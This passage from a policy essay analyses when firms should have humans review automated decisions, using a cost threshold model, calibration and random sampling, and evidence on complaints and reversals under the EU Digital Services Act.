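If one customer in ten recovers the £40, each review saves the retailer 20 pence, so it won't pay £1 for one. Few people would go to a tribunal over £40. Moffatt went over a few hundred dollars, and the decision came 15 months after his flights. A regulator can restore the incentive to review by fining the retailer or making it compensate everyone affected, including those who never complained. But the regulator first has to discover the problem, and losses of £40 each among thousands of strangers don't attract much attention. Requiring the retailer to review a sample and keep the results would help the CMA find the problem.

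Customers may struggle to prove what an AI agent told them. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a customer who speaks to a voice agent on the phone usually has no record, and the agent may give a different answer if she asks again. Signed mandates prove what the customer authorised and what the seller charged, but not what the agent told her before she signed. Businesses could keep the conversation and send the customer a copy, as Mills's call for auditable records implies. If a business couldn't produce the conversation, a court could presume that the customer's account was correct, provided it was reasonable. Keeping these records would cost far less than having an employee approve each conversation, though it would mean storing a lot of personal data.

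**Irreversible purchases.** Money can make up for a wasted £180 ticket, but not for missing a wedding because the agent booked the wrong date. A right to compensation is also worth little if the agent's provider has gone bankrupt or the payment went to a fraudster who has disappeared. British customers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover flights. It is reasonable to require the customer to approve the basket when a purchase is both costly to her and impossible to undo. Most people rarely make such purchases, so she is more likely to read the request than if it were her 71st that month.

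Sometimes a seller can make the purchase reversible instead. American rules have long required airlines to let customers cancel for free within 24 hours, or hold the fare for that long, if they book at least a week before departure. If Britain had such a rule, Priya's agent could buy the ticket at 11 a.m. She could then read the conditions after her shift and switch to the flexible fare if it was still on sale. The airline might have to resell her seat, which is easy for a flight in March and much harder for one that leaves tonight.

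## Choosing which decisions a person should review

Asking Priya to confirm only purchases that are expensive and irreversible is a simple form of *selective review*, in which a person reviews some decisions and software handles the rest. A company that makes thousands of decisions a day needs a more exact way to choose which ones a person reviews, based on how likely each decision is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much a reviewer would help.

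### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an online marketplace uses software to suspend sellers who seem to be selling counterfeits. For each suspension, let

- *p* be the chance that the software's decision is wrong;
- *d* be the chance that a reviewer corrects it if it is wrong;
- *f* be the chance that a reviewer spoils it if it is correct;
- *L* be the loss from a wrong decision;
- *c* be the cost of the review, including the cost of delay.

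On average, a review saves *p* × *d* × *L* by correcting errors and loses (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* by creating new ones. It pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* + *c*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*f* × *L* + *c*) / ((*d* + *f*) × *L*).

Suppose a mistake costs everyone involved a total of €2,000, whether an honest seller loses business or buyers receive fakes. A review costs €20, and the reviewer corrects half of the wrong suspensions but also lifts 2 percent of the correct ones. Review is then worth its cost when the chance that a suspension is wrong exceeds 60/1,040, or about 5.8 percent. If the marketplace reviews 1,000 suspensions that each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the reviewer corrects 50 wrong suspensions and mistakenly lifts 18 correct ones. The reviews cost €20,000 and prevent a net €64,000 of losses.

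The threshold depends heavily on the reviewer. If *d* falls to 0.2, perhaps because the reviewer sees only a fraud score and not the seller's invoices, the threshold rises to 13.6 percent. Hurried or poorly informed reviewers should therefore see only the most doubtful cases. Reviewers differed widely in the experiments, so the marketplace should measure *d* and *f* for its own staff.

Even if review were free, the threshold would be 3.8 percent, because the reviewer changes some correct decisions to wrong ones. A €20 review never pays if less than €40 is at stake, because even when a decision is certain to be wrong, the reviewer has only a 50 percent chance of correcting it.

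A firm with too few reviewers should rank cases by the expected benefit of review, not just by the chance of error. For example, reviewing a suspension that has a 6 percent chance of being wrong, and would cost €20,000 if it were, is worth about €204 after costs. Reviewing a €100 refund refusal loses about €12, even though the refusal has a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

### Why a firm may review too little

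So far *L* has included everybody's losses, but the marketplace bears only part of them, as does the retailer whose customers rarely recover a wrongly refused refund. If the marketplace's share of the €2,000 is €200, mostly in lost fees, reviewing a suspension saves it money only when the suspension has more than a 23 percent chance of being wrong. If the chance is 10 percent, a review would be worth €44 to everyone together but would cost the marketplace about €14 more than it gained, so the marketplace will skip it.

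This gap between private and social loss is the economic reason to require the firm to review cases between 5.8 and 23 percent. It doesn't justify requiring review of every case, because below 5.8 percent a review would cost more than it saves, even if sellers' losses count as much as the firm's.

The marketplace may also ignore part of the cost of review. If €8 of the €20 is what the seller loses while waiting, the marketplace counts only €12, and its threshold falls to about 15 percent, which is still far too high.

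A lender has more reason to check for some mistakes than for others. Jana's bank loses twelve times as much when it approves someone who defaults as when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It therefore has a good reason to check doubtful approvals and much less reason to check refusals, which are the decisions that applicants want a person to review.

The rule also requires a monetary value for every factor. A seller may want a hearing even if it is unlikely to change the result, and lawmakers can reasonably increase *L* to account for that. Colorado's draft factors for commercially reasonable review include many of the same considerations but don't assign them weights.

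### Sending uncertain cases to a person

To use the rule, a firm needs an estimate of *p* for each case. Many models produce this estimate or a score that the firm can convert into one. In 1970 C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, published a rule, known as the *reject option*, for when such a machine should decline to answer. It should decline when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error.

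For the marketplace, that fraction is €20/€2,000, so Chow's rule would send every suspension with more than a 1 percent chance of error to a person. The cost rule gives the same threshold if the reviewer is perfect (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0). The difference between 1 percent and 5.8 percent comes entirely from the reviewer's mistakes.

More recent methods, called *learning to defer*, account for those mistakes. A developer trains a model on past cases that include the software's decision, the reviewer's decision and the right answer. The model learns where people do better than the software, as well as where the software is unsure. Suppose two suspensions each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. One depends on a blurred photo of a label, which a reviewer can read no better than the software, so *d* is 0.1 and the threshold is 25 percent. In the other, the seller has uploaded invoices, so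 *d* is 0.8 and the threshold is 3.7 percent. Only the second suspension should go to a person, because only its chance of being wrong is above its threshold.

It is hard to find enough past cases with a known right answer. A bank, for example, doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan. The model also goes out of date when experienced reviewers leave or the firm gives reviewers less time.

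All these methods need *calibrated* estimates. For example, of the decisions to which the software gives a 10 percent chance of error, about 10 percent should be wrong. A firm can check this by having people carefully re-examine a few hundred cases at each estimated level of risk. If 25 percent of the cases rated at 10 percent turn out to be wrong, the estimates are too low, and even a well-chosen threshold can miss decisions that a person should review.

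### Confident errors

Any system that selects uncertain cases for review would probably miss Jana's refusal. Her estimated default risk was 14 percent, far above the bank's cut-off of 7.7 percent. If the bank sent an officer only the applications between 6 and 9 percent, hers would not be included. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that the unpaid phone bill belongs to someone else.

A real case in the Netherlands had a similar cause. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, a man named Jason had waited a long time for social housing without being invited to a viewing. He asked for his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage. An exclusion based on a wrong number looks as clear-cut as a correct one.

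Language models can have the same problem for a different reason. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes fabricated answers that are fluent, authoritative and "visually indistinguishable from correct ones". It adds that a provider can update a model without the customer noticing, and change how the model behaves throughout an application. An update may therefore make the firm's calibrated threshold useless.

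Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. It marks 5,000 as uncertain, including 1,200 of the wrong ones. A reviewer with the same skill as before corrects 600 of those errors and spoils 76 correct decisions. The other 800 errors are among the 95,000 unmarked decisions. The error rate there is only 0.84 percent, far below the threshold for review, so the firm should not review them all and needs another way to find the 800 errors.

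### What 300 random cases can show

A random sample doesn't depend on the software's opinion of its own work. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases is

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate is 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A firm that finds none in 300 cases can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 percent. The 95 percent upper limit after *n* cases without an error is roughly 3/*n*, so a firm that wants to show a rate below 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

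An error rate of 1 percent would still mean 1,000 mistakes a day if the system makes 100,000 decisions a day. The calculation also assumes that the people checking the sample recognise every error. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 shows only that the rate is below about 2 percent. These checkers should therefore have more time than ordinary reviewers. They should also look at original documents and, where possible, ask the person concerned, because confirming that Jana's data match her credit file would not reveal that the file is wrong.

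A sample of all decisions can also miss errors that affect only a small group, as with the retailer's extended returns period. The firm could draw a separate sample of 300 decisions from any group where it suspects a problem.

In the example with 800 hidden errors, a careful check of 300 supposedly safe decisions would find two or three errors on average, with about an 8 percent chance of finding none. Correcting two or three decisions achieves almost nothing by itself, but if one of them involves a namesake's debt, the firm can add a fixed rule that a person must review every refusal based on a debt at an unfamiliar address. Those cases may have an error rate well above 5.8 percent, even though the software was confident about all of them.

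### What complaints show under the Digital Services Act

Jana can recognise in seconds that a debt isn't hers, because she has information that neither the bank's software nor a random sample of files contains. Complaints are therefore a good way to find errors the software made with high confidence, if the people affected complain.

The largest body of data comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists marketplaces such as Zalando and Temu, as well as social networks, among the biggest platforms the DSA covers. Under Article 20, a platform that removes someone's content or suspends an account must generally offer a free way to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. The original decision can still be fully automated,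 so this is a form of review on request. The wording also doesn't prevent software from drafting the answers or one employee from supervising many of them.

Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found a reversal rate of 39.1 percent among 45.3 million complaints. The rates varied widely between services.

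| Service | Complaints decided | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

So a complaint is strong evidence that a decision should be reviewed again. Even if only half of the reversals corrected real errors, about one in five contested decisions was wrong, which is more than three times the 5.8 percent threshold. The stakes on a social network are often much lower than €2,000, but the cost of rereading a short post is often much lower too.

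The rates are a poor measure of how often each platform makes mistakes. SHEIN may reverse so many decisions because sellers supply a missing document when they complain, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good or that its reviews of complaints are superficial. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for repeated unfounded complaints in those six months, or one for every five complaints it decided. The suspensions may also deter people with valid complaints.

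The number of people who complain at all matters more. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives TikTok's own count of the actions it took under its rules in the same period, about 259 million. The complaints amount to only about 6 percent of that number, and the figure for Snapchat is 0.7 percent. Both percentages are rough because users can also complain when a platform leaves up something they reported.

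TikTok acts on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. The company reported a *precision* of 97.6 percent for its automated moderation, which means that 2.4 percent of the posts it flagged as violations weren't. At that rate, its 259 million actions would include about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, even though users contested only a small fraction of its decisions. The two figures may cover different kinds of decision, and a reversal isn't always an admission of error. But if they are comparable, TikTok's internal checks miss mistakes that its users notice.

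### When someone outside the platform decides

A user who loses a complaint can take it to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5 percent of the disputes that reached a decision.

That figure probably makes the platforms look worse than they are. For example, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that this body made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, and that users won 88 percent of them. But 7,378 were *default decisions*, which the centre made in the user's favour because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. In the 2,907 cases where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time.

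The evidence is thinnest for account suspensions, which are closest to the marketplace example. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but had enough information to decide fewer than 150 on their merits. It overturned 35 percent of those. The platforms chose what to send, so nobody can tell whether the undecided cases were similar. The centre's decisions don't bind platforms and take 65 days on average, which is a long time for a seller without an income.

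The design of a platform's forms can affect how many complaints it receives. In preliminary findings, the European Commission objected to unnecessary steps in forms for reporting illegal content, which may discourage people from using the forms, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*. On 30 November 2026, Meta accepted binding commitments to make reporting and complaining easier on Facebook and Instagram. It has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that wrongful account suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

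The change at Meta could provide evidence about whom the old form discouraged. If many more people complain after March 2027 and Meta still reverses the same share of contested decisions, then the people who used to stay silent probably had equally good cases. If the share falls sharply, the old form was mainly discouraging weak complaints.

### People who never complain

The 2026 Dutch survey helps explain the silence. In April 2025, researchers working for the Dutch data protection authority questioned 1,480 members of a citizens' panel. Thirty-seven percent didn't know that they had a right to human intervention when software makes an important decision about them. Even in the most digitally skilled group, 40 percent didn't know. True awareness may be lower, because only 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

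Nineteen percent of respondents had experienced an adverse decision that an organisation couldn't explain, though not necessarily one made by software. Of these, 44 percent complained to the organisation, 5 percent went to the data protection authority and 39 percent made no complaint. Among those who hadn't complained, 31 percent didn't know they could, 27 percent didn't know where or how, and 18 percent saw no point. The percentages for these reasons are based on only about 110 people, so each could easily be off by 8 or 9 points.

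Many people also don't recognise automated decisions. When the researchers described a case like Jason's, only 36 percent thought an algorithm was likely responsible, and 39 percent thought so for repeated rejections by large employers.

Suppose the marketplace wrongly suspends 1,000 sellers and 44 percent of them complain. A reviewer who catches half of the errors in those complaints would restore 220 accounts, leaving 780 sellers suspended. Training the reviewer to catch 80 percent would help another 132 sellers. Persuading all 1,000 to complain, without the extra training, would help another 280. A suspension notice with a clear reason and a button marked "Ask a person to check this" might therefore do more good than better training, and would cost less.

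Even then, the marketplace needs to check a random sample of the sellers its software cleared to find those who sell fakes but haven't been reported by a buyer, just as an insurer needs random samples to find wrongly paid claims.

### What a regulator could inspect

A regulator that required selective review would have to check that a firm was choosing the right cases and that its reviewers were catching errors. Five measures would help, but a firm could manipulate each of them.

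| Measure | How a firm could game it | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review threshold | Use overconfident estimates, so that few cases reach it | Compare the estimates with a random sample |
| Planted test errors | Plant obvious mistakes, or let staff recognise the test files | Supply the files, based on errors that past complaints revealed |
| Override rate | Have staff reverse decisions where little is at stake | Re-examine a sample of overrides and confirmations |
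| Review time | Leave files open on the screen | Check which documents the reviewer opened and how many files each person closed |
| Reversals after complaints | Make complaining difficult, or reject valid complaints | Compare complaints with all adverse outcomes, and re-examine some rejected complaints |

A firm should have to state the loss it used to calculate its threshold for human review. A marketplace could honestly report a threshold of 23 percent and have calculated it correctly from a loss of €200. An inspector would learn the most from the €200 figure, and the regulator could then require the marketplace to use €2,000 instead.

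**Planted errors** are the most direct test of whether reviewers can disagree with the software. Bauer argues that this ability declines as a system gets better. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of errors made with AI assistance. When software is rarely wrong, reviewers get little practice catching errors and their employer has few natural ones to count, so planted errors become more valuable.

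The test also needs correct files, because a reviewer who overturns everything will catch every planted error. A firm should therefore report both *d* and *f*.

A reviewer's override rate doesn't show whether the reviewer removes errors or adds them. Suppose 10 percent of the decisions that reach two reviewers are wrong. The first reviewer corrects 50 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct decisions. The second corrects 30 percent and wrongly changes 4.2 percent. Both override the software in about 6.8 percent of cases, but per 1,000 decisions, the first removes a net 32 errors while the second adds about eight. A legal minimum override rate would make this problem worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to change decisions at random.

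Very short review times are good evidence of rubber-stamping, as the dispute over Cigna's 1.2 seconds shows. A long time is only weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Inspectors should also check individual times as well as the average, since nine files reviewed in five seconds each and one in 20 minutes average just over two minutes.

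A firm should publish its numbers of adverse outcomes, complaints and reversals together. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how many it upheld, so readers can't tell whether complaining helps.

Accuracy figures need similar care, because when violations are rare, software that flags almost nothing is nearly always right. YouTube reported that its moderation of users' content was 98.9 percent accurate but had a *recall* of 0.15 percent, meaning it caught fewer than two in every 1,000 violations. Its recall for advertisements was 99.96 percent, so it may have measured recall differently for the two kinds of content.

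The DSA's experience also suggests that a standard form isn't enough. Platforms have to send individual decisions to a public database and publish totals in separate reports. Since early 2026 the reports have followed a common template, which lets outsiders compare them with the database (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for eight social media platforms and found substantial inconsistencies at every one. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check the reports before publication, which would catch missing fields and wrong codes but not a false number in the right format.

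An inspector could rely less on a firm's own figures by drawing 300 decisions at random and paying independent experts to re-examine them. At an hour per case and €40 an hour, this would cost €12,000. The inspector would first have to check that the list of decisions was complete. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but the public database contained only about 170,000. Sampling from the database would have excluded more than 99 percent of the decisions.
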